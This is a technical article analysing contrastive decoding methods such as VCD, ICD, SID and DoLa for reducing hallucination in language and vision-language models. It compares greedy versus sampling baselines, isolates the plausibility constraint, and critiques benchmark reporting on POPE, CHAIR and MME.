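# Comparing decoding methods that aim to reduce hallucination under matched conditions

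## How a model picks its next token, and how hallucination is measured

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Vision-language models do the same but take an image as input along with the text. Both can hallucinate, which means they produce fluent output that is false or that the image or source text does not support. Naming the wrong capital city is a factuality error, while mentioning a dog in the caption of a photograph that has none is a faithfulness error, because the caption does not match the input. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) surveys both kinds. Most of the work on text models discussed here concerns false facts, and most of the work on vision-language models concerns objects that are not in the image.

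Developers can reduce hallucination by retraining a model or letting it look things up, but changing its decoding method is cheaper. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines decoding as the procedure that turns a model's output distributions into a sequence of tokens. A decoding method does not change the model's weights and needs no training data. Several such methods reportedly produce large drops in hallucination, but it is hard to tell which part of the method, or of the test, caused the drop.

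### From logits to a token

At every step the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. Only differences between logits affect the relative probabilities of tokens, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The difference between two competing tokens' logits is their margin.

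In this invented example, a photograph shows a dog beside a bowl, and the caption so far reads "A dog lies on the kitchen floor next to a". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a vocabulary of five tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 42.9% |
| bowl | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.0% |
| table | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% |
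| cat | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| skateboard | 0 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 5.8% |

Only the bowl is there. "Chair" ranks first because chairs are common in kitchens, and such errors are typical. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested several early models on MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. About half of the objects the models hallucinated were among the ten most frequent in the collection.

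Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "chair" every time in this example. Direct sampling draws at random from the full distribution at temperature 1. It writes "chair" in about 64 runs out of 100, "bowl" in 23, and one of the other three words in the rest. Sampling can therefore pick the true word here, which greedy decoding never does. When the true word is already the most probable, sampling can only add errors, since greedy decoding would be right every time. Sampling also makes scores vary from run to run, so careful authors average over several runs.

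Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, as the last two columns show. Close to 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Two other common settings exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with k = 2 "chair" has 73% and "bowl" 27%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "table" is also kept because "chair" and "bowl" add up to only 87%. The number of tokens top-p keeps depends on the shape of the distribution, while a fixed k can keep too many tokens when the distribution is sharp and too few when it is flat.

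The word "sampling" can therefore mean different procedures, even within one paper. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used top-p 0.9 with top-k 50 for descriptions, but sampled from the full distribution for yes-or-no questions.

### Subtracting a weakened pass

Contrastive decoding changes the logits before any of these rules applies. It runs the model twice at each step. The original pass is the ordinary one. In the weakened pass something is degraded, ideally so that the model hallucinates more. The general formula is

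new score = (1 + α) × original logit − α × weakened logit

which is the same as the original logit plus α times the difference between the two passes. The multiplier α is the contrast strength, and α = 0 gives back ordinary decoding. The new scores then go through the softmax, and the user still has to decide between greedy decoding and some form of sampling.

Suppose that adding noise to the photograph leaves "chair" at 4, because that guess came from the word "kitchen" and not from the pixels, but lowers "bowl" from 3 to 1.5. With α = 1, the new score of "chair" is 2 × 4 − 4 = 4, and that of "bowl" is 2 × 3 − 1.5 = 4.5. The true word, "bowl", trailed by 1 and now leads by 0.5. If the noise had lowered "chair" more than "bowl", the same arithmetic would have widened the error. The formula doesn't identify the true token, so the result depends on which logits the weakening lowers most.

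The idea began as a remedy for dull and rambling text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model from those of a large one in the same family, for instance a model with 125 million parameters from one with 13 billion. Repetition and incoherence are worse in small models, so the subtraction favours what only the large model does well. The later methods aimed at hallucination usually take both passes from a single model. They differ in how they weaken it:

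- VCD (visual contrastive decoding) adds random noise to the image. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, motivate it with a photograph of a black banana: as the noise grows, "black" loses probability and the model falls back on "yellow" and "green".
- ICD (instruction contrastive decoding) leaves the image clean and puts a misleading role before the instruction, such as "You are a confused object detector". It comes from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*.
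- SID, by Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, works on the image tokens, the pieces into which the model divides a picture. After the early layers it keeps only the pieces that receive the least attention, meaning the least weight in the computation of the next token.
- AvisC, by Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, keeps only the few image tokens that draw the most attention and sets all the others to zero.
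- DoLa, by Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, is for text models. It reads off a prediction from an earlier layer, which it selects anew for each token, and subtracts that from the prediction of the last layer.

SID and AvisC rest on opposite accounts of attention. Huo and colleagues found that a model given only the low-attention tokens answered yes-or-no questions with nearly 50% accuracy, no better than chance. In examples from Woo and colleagues, removing the low-attention tokens pushed answers towards 50:50, while removing the high-attention ones changed little. The two groups measured attention at different points in the network, which may explain the disagreement. Still, the rationale for a weakened pass shouldn't be taken as proof that the pass does what its designers intended.

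The notation also varies between papers. The papers on VCD, SID and AvisC use the formula above. Wang and colleagues leave out the "1 +" and subtract a multiple of the weakened logit from the unscaled original logit. DoLa and the 2022 method subtract one log-probability from the other, with no adjustable strength. The ICD paper, DoLa and the 2022 method also use α for the threshold called β here. This threshold belongs to the plausibility constraint, a rule in VCD, ICD, SID and DoLa that drops every token whose original probability is below β times that of the most probable token. At the usual β = 0.1, the cutoff in the kitchen example is 6.4%, and only "chair", "bowl" and "table" remain.

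A second full pass slows decoding. *Beyond Logits* (2026), a paper on a related attention-based method, reports 0.28 seconds per question for ordinary decoding and 0.54 for VCD. Both figures are for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model used throughout this literature. DoLa adds little delay because the model computes the earlier layer's output anyway.

### Benchmarks for images

Li and colleagues introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones, so the right answer is yes half the time. POPE has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version picks any absent object, and the popular version picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset. The adversarial version, usually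 the hardest, picks absent objects that often occur with the ones in the picture, such as a fork where there is a dining table. Leng and colleagues used 500 images from each of three collections, with six questions per image in each version, for a total of 27,000 questions.

Papers report accuracy on POPE and F1, which combines precision (the share of yes answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). They should also report the yes rate, the share of all questions that the model answers with yes, because a model that almost always says yes can have an F1 well above its accuracy. In the original tests, the early model mPLUG-Owl said yes to 96% of the random questions. Its accuracy was 53%, close to chance, but its F1 was 68%.

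POPE scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the images are identical, because the prompts can differ. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) adds "Please answer yes or no" after each question. Woo and colleagues deliberately left out any instruction to answer in one word because they had noticed that it changed performance considerably.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) scores free descriptions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

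- CHAIR-S is the number of captions with at least one hallucinated object, divided by the number of all captions. (The original definition counts sentences, at a time when a caption was one sentence.)
- CHAIR-I is the number of hallucinated object mentions, divided by the number of all object mentions.

Lower scores are better for both CHAIR-I and CHAIR-S. One of the paper's examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture without a bench. One of the caption's three objects is false, so CHAIR-I is 0.33, and CHAIR-S is 1 because the caption contains a false object. The scoring program looks for 80 types of object from MSCOCO, maps synonyms onto them ("player" counts as "person"), and checks them against the image annotations and human-written captions. It doesn't count wrong colours, wrong positions or objects outside the 80 types. Neither score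 penalises a caption for leaving things out.

*MME* (2023) is a broader test with 14 subtasks. Ten test perception, such as counting objects or naming colours, and four test cognition, such as arithmetic and translation. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. *MM-LIMA* (2023) explains that a subtask's score adds the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so each subtask is worth up to 200 points. The maximum for the whole test is 2,800.

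Papers on hallucination often use only the four subtasks on existence, count, position and colour, which have a maximum combined score of 800. Small differences in this score mean little. For example, Woo and colleagues measured 509 ± 31 for LLaVA-1.5 without contrastive decoding and 512 ± 32 with VCD.

LLaVA-Bench is much smaller, with 24 images and 60 open-ended questions about scenes, memes, paintings and sketches. Leng and colleagues used it for case studies, while other authors report an overall score for answer quality.

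### Benchmarks for text

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. In its multiple-choice form, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of several ready-made answers, some true and some false, rather than having the model write its own. Under MC1, the model scores on a question only if it assigns the correct answer the highest probability. Chuang and colleagues call MC1 a "winner takes all" measure and consider it more sensitive to fluctuations than MC2 and MC3, which average over all the true and false answers.

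FACTOR applies the same principle to longer passages from news and Wikipedia, testing whether the model gives the true continuation a higher probability than altered versions of it. A decoding method can change these scores only by changing the probabilities, so the choice between greedy decoding and sampling does not affect them.

FActScore assesses text the model wrote, typically short biographies. It splits the text into single factual statements and reports the share supported by a reference source such as Wikipedia.

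### Where a gain can come from

Leng and colleagues reported that VCD with the plausibility constraint raised F1 on POPE by as much as 7.4 points over direct sampling. The contrast may have lowered the scores of absent objects, as intended. But some of the gain may have come from the constraint, which removes improbable tokens and needs no second pass. A stronger baseline, such as greedy decoding, might have left less room for improvement. On a yes-or-no test, a method can also improve the score simply by increasing how often a model answers yes, if the model did so too rarely before.

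*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributes the improvements on POPE to the constraint and the extra yes answers, and concludes that contrastive decoding does not mitigate hallucination at all. Chen and colleagues agree that both distort the usual scores, and add that changes in a description's wording can alter how many objects the model hallucinates later in the same text. But when they compared the logits of true and absent objects before any filtering, some contrasts favoured the true object on most images, though VCD did so on fewer than half with the same model.

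An overall score cannot settle the disagreement, because several of these causes can affect it at once. Separating them requires matched conditions, in which the methods differ only in the component being tested. Testing the constraint means sampling with it but without the contrast. Testing the contrast means comparing two runs that use the same constraint and the same rule for choosing the token, only one of which includes the weakened pass.

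## Greedy decoding or sampling: how the choice of baseline changes the result

A method's reported gain is the difference between a model's score with the method and its baseline score without it. For the baseline, most researchers have the model pick its tokens by either greedy decoding or direct sampling. On several benchmarks, the gap between the scores from these two baselines is larger than the gain from the method under test.

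### Why greedy decoding usually wins when one answer is right

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions. It gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on nine of them and 0.2 on the tenth. Greedy decoding always gets the first nine right and the tenth wrong, so it scores 90%. Direct sampling gets each of the first nine right in 90% of runs and the tenth right in 20%, so its expected score is (9 × 0.9 + 0.2) / 10 = 83%.

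Both scores come from the same probabilities, so the seven-point difference doesn't measure how well the model processes the picture. Under sampling, each question adds the probability of its right answer to the expected total. Under greedy decoding, it adds 1 if the right answer is the most probable one and 0 if it isn't. Greedy decoding scores 0.1 more than sampling on each of the nine easy questions and 0.2 less on the hard one.

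Greedy decoding can also score lower than sampling. If the right answer had a probability of 0.4 on all ten questions, greedy decoding would score 0% and sampling 40%. But a model that ranks the wrong answer first so often is a poor model. For a calibrated model, whose answers with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, greedy decoding never scores lower on average. With an 80:20 split on every question, it scores 80%. Sampling picks the favoured answer 80% of the time and is right in 80% of those cases. It picks the other answer 20% of the time and is right in 20% of those cases. Its expected score is therefore 64% + 4% = 68%.

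Real models show the same pattern. In *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on AMBER, a benchmark with 14,216 questions about objects, attributes and relations in pictures. LLaVA-1.5 answered 81.5% correctly with greedy decoding and 73.5% with sampling. For Qwen-VL-Chat the figures were 84.0% and 79.9%, and for DeepSeek-VL-Chat 85.2% and 83.7%. The gap depends on how much probability a model gives to answers other than its top one, so no fixed correction can convert a sampled score into a greedy one.

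The method in that paper, PTI, adjusts the model's stored representation of the image and prompt once, before the model generates its first token. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 0.5 points under greedy decoding and by 1.1 under sampling. Comparing PTI under greedy decoding with the unmodified model under sampling would have shown a gain of 8.5 points, of which 8.0 came from the switch to greedy decoding.

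The scoring rule also affects the result. In their multiple-choice test, Chen and colleagues asked every question five times, rotating the options to cancel out any preference for a position, and counted the question as correct if at least three answers were right. This vote removes most of the penalty for sampling. In the ten-question example, a question with a 0.9 probability of a right answer on each draw is counted as correct 99.1% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.2 is counted as correct 5.8% of the time. If the order of the options doesn't change these probabilities, the expected score rises from 83% to 89.8%, almost the greedy result.

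### One method against two baselines

Yin and colleagues ran VCD with both greedy decoding and sampling on four benchmarks besides POPE. One of them, NoCaps, tests captions for images containing objects that are missing from the usual captioning data. The brackets show the change from the plain model in the same setting.

| Benchmark | Plain, sampling | VCD, sampling | Plain, greedy | VCD, greedy |
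|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception (higher is better) | 1282.1 | 1361.7 (+79.6) | 1475.1 | 1389.9 (−85.2) |
| MME cognition (higher is better) | 286.7 | 278.6 (−8.1) | 349.6 | 294.6 (−55.0) |
| CHAIR-S (lower is better) | 23.2 | 25.8 (+2.6) | 21.6 | 25.4 (+3.8) |
| CHAIR-I (lower is better) | 7.7 | 8.3 (+0.6) | 7.2 | 8.1 (+0.9) |
| NoCaps (higher is better) | 81.4 | 80.9 (−0.5) | 83.8 | 81.2 (−2.6) |
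| LLaVA-Bench (higher is better) | 64.3 | 64.2 (−0.1) | 65.7 | 64.6 (−1.1) |

On MME perception, VCD scores 79.6 points above the plain model when both use sampling, but 85.2 points below it when both use greedy decoding. The result reverses because switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises the plain model's score by 193.0 points and VCD's by only 28.2. VCD probably gains less because its plausibility constraint already brings its sampled run close to greedy decoding.

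The difference is larger when one of VCD and the plain model uses greedy decoding and the other uses sampling. Greedy VCD beats the sampled plain model by 107.8 points, and sampled VCD trails the greedy plain model by 113.4 points.

In the other rows (MME cognition, CHAIR, NoCaps and LLaVA-Bench), VCD did worse than the plain model under both greedy decoding and sampling, though the losses looked smaller under sampling. On LLaVA-Bench, for example, the loss was 1.1 points under greedy decoding and 0.1 under sampling.

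SID behaved much like VCD. Compared with the plain model, it gained 82.5 points on MME perception under sampling but lost 78.7 under greedy decoding, and on LLaVA-Bench it gained 0.2 and lost 0.8. It was worse on the other four metrics in both settings, by 2.6 points under sampling and 45.5 under greedy decoding on MME cognition, 2.0 and 3.3 on CHAIR-S, 0.2 and 0.3 on CHAIR-I, and 0.2 and 1.9 on NoCaps. The paper marks the NoCaps result under sampling as a gain, although 81.2 is below 81.4.

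Yin and colleagues do not say which of their three models produced these scores, and they do not report the spread over repeated runs. Scores can vary widely between runs. When Leng and colleagues ran the four hallucination subtasks of MME five times with direct sampling, LLaVA-1.5's combined score had a mean of 565 and a standard deviation of 33 points. Differences of a few tenths on NoCaps or LLaVA-Bench are therefore weak evidence, and even the gain of 79.6 would be more convincing with repeated runs. The 193-point gap between the two plain baselines is much harder to attribute to chance.

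Captions have no single right wording, so the arithmetic of the ten questions only partly applies. But each time a caption mentions an object, sampling may pick an improbable one that isn't in the picture, and the false word then becomes part of the context for the rest of the caption. In the PTI paper, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S was 47.4 with greedy decoding, 47.8 with beam search and 50.2 with direct sampling. Beam search here kept the five most probable partial texts at each step. For DeepSeek-VL-Chat, the scores were 25.8 with greedy decoding, 27.0 with beam search and 34.0 with sampling.

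Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, tried six ordinary settings on LLaVA-1.5. Greedy decoding again had the lowest CHAIR-S, at 48.8. Five kinds of sampling with top-p, top-k or a lower temperature ranged from 50.6 to 52.8. (CHAIR scores are best compared within a paper, because the images and prompts differ between papers.)

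The regime can also change how much a method helps, so a good result in one regime is weak evidence about the others. Zhang, Sun and colleagues reran PAI, an earlier method that needs no retraining, on LLaVA-1.5 and found that it lowered CHAIR-S from 47.4 to 22.8 under greedy decoding but only from 50.2 to 43.4 under sampling. VISTA, which shifts the model's internal activations at every step, lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's score from 43.6 to 30.0 under beam search. It made almost no difference under greedy decoding (39.6 to 39.0), and the score rose slightly under sampling, from 42.0 to 42.8.

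### What papers use as the ordinary baseline

The 2023 VCD paper labels its baseline "Regular" in every table and defines it as direct sampling. Leng and colleagues also sampled from VCD's adjusted distribution, so both sides of the comparison used the same regime except for VCD's own constraint. In a footnote, they note that other sampling strategies might yield better results and that the chosen settings serve as a constant baseline. The supplementary material covers some alternatives, but the main tables compare VCD with direct sampling, which is usually the weaker baseline on yes-or-no questions.

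Later papers have not settled on one convention. Chen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, without top-p or top-k limits, for the plain model and all four contrastive methods, and included no greedy baseline. How the model picks a token from the logits affects their accuracy figures but not their comparison of the logits themselves.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported caption results separately for greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, and described all three as widely used. Their "nucleus sampling" is top-p with p = 1, which excludes no tokens and is therefore the same as direct sampling. They reran every competing method with the same data, prompts and temperature, which is the best practice among these papers, but their POPE results cover only sampling and their MME results only greedy decoding. For captions, they reported VCD only under sampling and OPERA, which is built around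 beam search, only under beam search. They left out combinations that a method's official code did not support. The caption results therefore can't show whether VCD or OPERA works better, because the two methods were run with different decoding.

Some papers mix regimes without disclosing it. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is by a different group from the one that compared VCD under two regimes. Its method, DMAS, adds precomputed vectors to the activations of selected attention heads. The experiments use a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. But the "Regular" total for LLaVA-1.5 on the four hallucination subtasks of MME, 565.33, and all four subtask scores are identical to the direct-sampling figures in the 2023 VCD paper. The VCD scores also match, so the DMAS paper evidently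 copied both rows from it.

DMAS scored 659.99, and the paper's introduction and conclusion both highlight its 94.66-point improvement over that old sampled baseline. Zhang, Sun and colleagues measured 611.6 for plain LLaVA-1.5 on the same four subtasks with greedy decoding, which would reduce DMAS's lead to about 48 points. The exact number is uncertain because the two groups may have used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that roughly half of the reported gain came from the change in decoding regime.

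The paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues has the opposite problem. It tests MESA, which also shifts internal activations, and uses greedy decoding for everything except VCD and ICD, "for a fair comparison". Its POPE accuracies for VCD match the sampled ones from 2023 to the second decimal, on both MSCOCO and GQA images. This set-up puts contrastive methods at a disadvantage against greedy competitors. On CHAIR-S, VCD scored 56.3 and the greedy plain model 48.8, which makes VCD look 7.5 points worse. The plain model's sampled scores in the same paper were 50.6 to 52.8, so sampling may account for 2 to 4 of those points, which would still leave VCD worse than the plain model.

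Copying baseline scores is also common in work on text models, where it can be less harmful. In *HAVE*, Tong, Lin and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that uses the model's attention to favour words from the supplied documents. They took their baseline scores, including those for greedy decoding, from an earlier paper on DAGCD, another method, and said they followed the same settings and evaluation protocol. Greedy decoding has no random draws, so a copied greedy score should be easier to reproduce than a single sampled one.

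The risk is greater when the claimed gain is small. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of evidence, LLaMA2-7B-Chat gave exactly the expected answer to 53.33% of questions with greedy decoding, 55.31% with DAGCD and 55.65% with HAVE. A small difference in prompt formatting or software could plausibly erase HAVE's 0.34-point lead over DAGCD, but is less likely to erase its 2.32-point lead over greedy decoding. Only rerunning all three methods on the same machine with the same code would show whether HAVE beats DAGCD.

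### When sampling is the right baseline

Yin, Si and Wang call sampling "unjustifiable" on POPE, since variety has no value when the only possible answers are yes and no. This is a good argument for reporting greedy accuracy on such tests, but a weaker one for open-ended text. Greedy decoding with a fixed prompt produces the same caption or story opening every time, even if the user wants five different ones. Many deployed systems sample for this reason, and their developers need to know how often the sampled output is wrong. A method that lowers hallucination only under sampling can still be useful to them.

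Direct sampling at temperature 1 is still not the right stand-in for a deployed system, because developers can lower the temperature or cut off improbable tokens without a second pass through the model. In the six-way comparison on captions, top-p 0.7 combined with temperature 0.5 gave a CHAIR-S of 50.6, less than two points above greedy decoding. A contrastive method that needs an extra pass should at least beat such a setting. If the reason for sampling is variety, the comparison should also report how varied the outputs are, because a method could reduce hallucination simply by making decoding nearly greedy.

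Authors should therefore compare a method with the plain model within each regime, to see whether the method changes anything when the token-picking rule is the same. They should also compare it with the plain model in its best regime, to see whether the method is worth using for someone who can choose the regime.

In the caption tests by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, VCD improved DeepSeek-VL-Chat's results under sampling but did not beat the plain model with greedy decoding. It lowered CHAIR-S under sampling from 34.0 to 28.0, a clear improvement for anyone who has to sample, but plain greedy decoding scored 25.8 without a second pass. VCD also lowered CHAIR-I under sampling from 11.4 to 8.2, which only equals plain greedy decoding and is worse than the 7.5 of plain beam search. With PTI, LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR-S of 15.4 under greedy decoding and 25.8 under sampling, both well below the plain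 model's best score of 47.4.

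## The plausibility constraint tested on its own

Switching to greedy decoding helped VCD far less than it helped the plain model, probably because VCD's plausibility constraint had already removed many of the improbable tokens that sampling sometimes picks. Researchers can test this explanation by sampling with the constraint but without the contrast.

### The rule and the two failures behind it

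The constraint keeps a token w only if

p(w) ≥ β × p(most probable token)

Both probabilities come from the original pass, and every token that fails the test gets a probability of zero. Since the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, the test keeps every token whose logit is at most ln(1/β) below the highest one. At the usual β = 0.1, that distance is 2.30.

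Li and colleagues introduced the plausibility constraint in their 2022 paper on contrastive decoding and set the threshold to 0.1 throughout. Their contrast, a large model's log-probability minus a small one's, can fail in two ways.

The contrast score can be high for absurd tokens. In a passage that had already mentioned Hawaii and Honolulu, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the first is tens of thousands of times the second, so "NetMessage" got the highest contrast score, 10.6, ahead of the correct "1961".

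Subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's can also penalise obvious tokens. After the word piece "unic", both models gave the ending "orn" a probability of nearly 0.99. The two log-probabilities almost cancelled, leaving a score of 0.0006, which was lower than the scores of bad continuations. The plausibility constraint fixes this case by removing every other token, so "orn" is chosen whatever its score.

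Neither failure is related to hallucination. Li and colleagues also used beam search, which involves no random draws, so the constraint could not have helped by making sampling less random. The constraint gained that side effect when VCD and its successors combined it with direct sampling.

The formula in VCD and SID is less prone to the first failure, because it adds the contrast to the original score instead of replacing it. With α = 1, "NetMessage" would score −19.6 + 10.6 = −9.0, while "1961", with a probability of about 0.1, would score −2.3 before its own contrast is added, so greedy decoding would not pick "NetMessage". But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and if the contrast slightly raises the scores of many improbable ones, sampling will sometimes draw one of them.

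### The same threshold in min-p sampling

Constraint-only sampling is also a standalone decoding method called min-p. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists it beside top-k and top-p. Min-p's condition is the same inequality with p_min in place of β. If p_min is 0.1 and the top token has a probability of 95%, min-p removes every token below 9.5%. If the top token has a probability of only 5%, the cutoff falls to 0.5% and many more tokens stay in.

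However, *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) presents min-p for a different purpose, which is to keep text coherent when the model is confident and varied when it isn't. Anyone who wants the constraint's effect can therefore get it from a sampling rule that requires no second pass.

In the kitchen example from the first section, the constraint has little effect. With β = 0.1, it removes "cat" and "skateboard", and the remaining probabilities rise proportionally. "Chair" goes from 63.6% to 66.5%, and the true word, "bowl", goes from 23.4% to 24.5%. The chance of a false word falls only from 76.6% to 75.5%, because "chair" is false and the constraint never removes the most probable word.

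### When the constraint acts like greedy decoding

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the less likely one has probability p. The constraint drops it if p < β(1 − p), which rearranges to

p < β / (1 + β)

At β = 0.1, the constraint removes the less likely of two answers if its probability is below 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Sampling then gives the same result as greedy decoding. If the probability is above that limit, the constraint has no effect.

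| β | Drops the less likely answer if its probability is below | Equivalent margin in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 2.30 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

Yin and colleagues illustrate the effect with the question "Is there a cell phone in the image?" LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Direct sampling therefore gets this wrong in 8.8% of runs. The cutoff is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%, so the constraint removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly. "Yes" is only just below the cutoff, and the constraint would have kept it if the probabilities had been 90.8% and 9.2%.

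If the split is 70% to 30%, the cutoff is 7% and both answers remain. Constrained sampling then picks the less likely answer in 30% of runs, as direct sampling does, while greedy decoding never picks it. On a two-option question at β = 0.1, the constraint can change expected accuracy by at most 9.1 points, and it has no effect when the two probabilities are close, which is where sampling and greedy decoding differ most. Yin and colleagues' claim that it "reduces" sampling to greedy search is therefore exact only for confident predictions or a large β.

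The ten questions from the previous section, on which sampling scored 83% and greedy decoding 90%, show how sharp the cutoff is. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes nothing and the score stays at 83%, because the wrong answer to each of the nine easy questions has a probability of 10%, just above the cutoff of 9%. With β = 0.2, it removes the wrong answer to all nine but keeps both answers to the tenth question. The expected score rises to 92%, higher than with greedy decoding, because the model still gets the tenth question right in a fifth of runs.

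The number of real questions that fall inside the limit depends on the model's confidence. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured the margin between "Yes" and "No" on 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. Where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes, the median margin was 3.16, or about 96% for "Yes" and 4% for "No". The constraint at β = 0.1 therefore leaves "Yes" as the only answer on more than half of the questions the model answered yes to.

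On such questions the constraint also disables the contrast, because the subtraction can't bring back a token that the constraint has deleted, however strongly the weakened pass favours one answer. Huo and colleagues state that the constraint has no effect on greedy decoding. This is true of the plain model, whose top token always passes, but with a contrastive method the constraint can stop the contrast from overturning a confident answer.

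### Constraint-only sampling on yes-or-no questions

Yin and colleagues ran constraint-only sampling on POPE with images from GQA, where the models' answers were fairly balanced between yes and no. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method gained over direct sampling.

| Model and POPE version | Direct sampling | Constraint only | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 83.8 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
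| LLaVA-1.5-7B, popular | 77.3 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 75.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, random | 84.6 | +1.5 | +2.1 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, popular | 80.6 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, adversarial | 78.2 | +1.3 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B, random | 81.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B, popular | 76.8 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +0.7 | +1.1 |
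| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B, adversarial | 76.4 | +1.5 | +2.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |

The constraint alone added 1.2 to 1.6 points. (Yin and colleagues report an improvement of about 2.5% in their text, but their figures amount to 2% at most, even as a relative increase.) The constraint alone did better than ICD in all nine rows and at least as well as SID in eight. Since ICD and SID include the same constraint, their contrasts added nothing here and usually lowered the score slightly.

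VCD did better than the constraint alone in every row, with an average gain of 2.0 points against 1.4. The difference is only 0.1 points in three rows, or about three questions out of 3,000, but reaches 1.1 or 1.2 points in others. VCD also made the models answer yes more often, by 2.5 to 8.4 points, whereas the constraint changed the yes rate by at most 0.7 points. Yin and colleagues conclude that the constraint explains nearly all of the gains from contrastive decoding. This fits their figures for ICD and SID, but for VCD the constraint accounts for roughly 70% of the average gain.

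The share varies between image collections. On MSCOCO, the constraint alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random version by 1.8 points, and VCD raised it by 4.2. On A-OKVQA, the third collection, the constraint alone beat VCD with the same model in all three versions, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. These two sets of results call for caution because every ICD score for LLaVA-1.5-7B is identical to the constraint-only score, including F1 and the yes rate. Either ICD's contrast changed none of the scores in six tests, or someone entered the same runs twice.

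The same paper gives greedy scores for both LLaVA models, so the constraint can be compared with greedy decoding. On GQA's random questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.8% with direct sampling, 85.4% with the constraint and 89.4% with greedy decoding, so the constraint closed 29% of the gap between direct sampling and greedy decoding. Over all three image collections and both model sizes, it closed between 19% and 57%. At β = 0.1, constrained sampling on POPE is still a good deal worse than greedy decoding, as the derivation suggests for questions on which the model is unsure.

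Yin and colleagues also tried constraint-only sampling on the other benchmarks from the previous section. Comparing VCD and SID with constraint-only sampling isolates the effect of the contrast, because all three sample under the same constraint.

| Benchmark | Constraint only, compared with direct sampling | VCD, compared with constraint only | SID, compared with constraint only |
|---|---|---|---|
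| MME perception (higher is better) | +110.3 | −30.7 | −27.8 |
| MME cognition (higher is better) | +15.9 | −24.0 | −18.5 |
| CHAIR-S (lower is better) | −0.8 | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| CHAIR-I (lower is better) | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| NoCaps (higher is better) | +1.7 | −2.2 | −1.9 |
| LLaVA-Bench (higher is better) | +1.0 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

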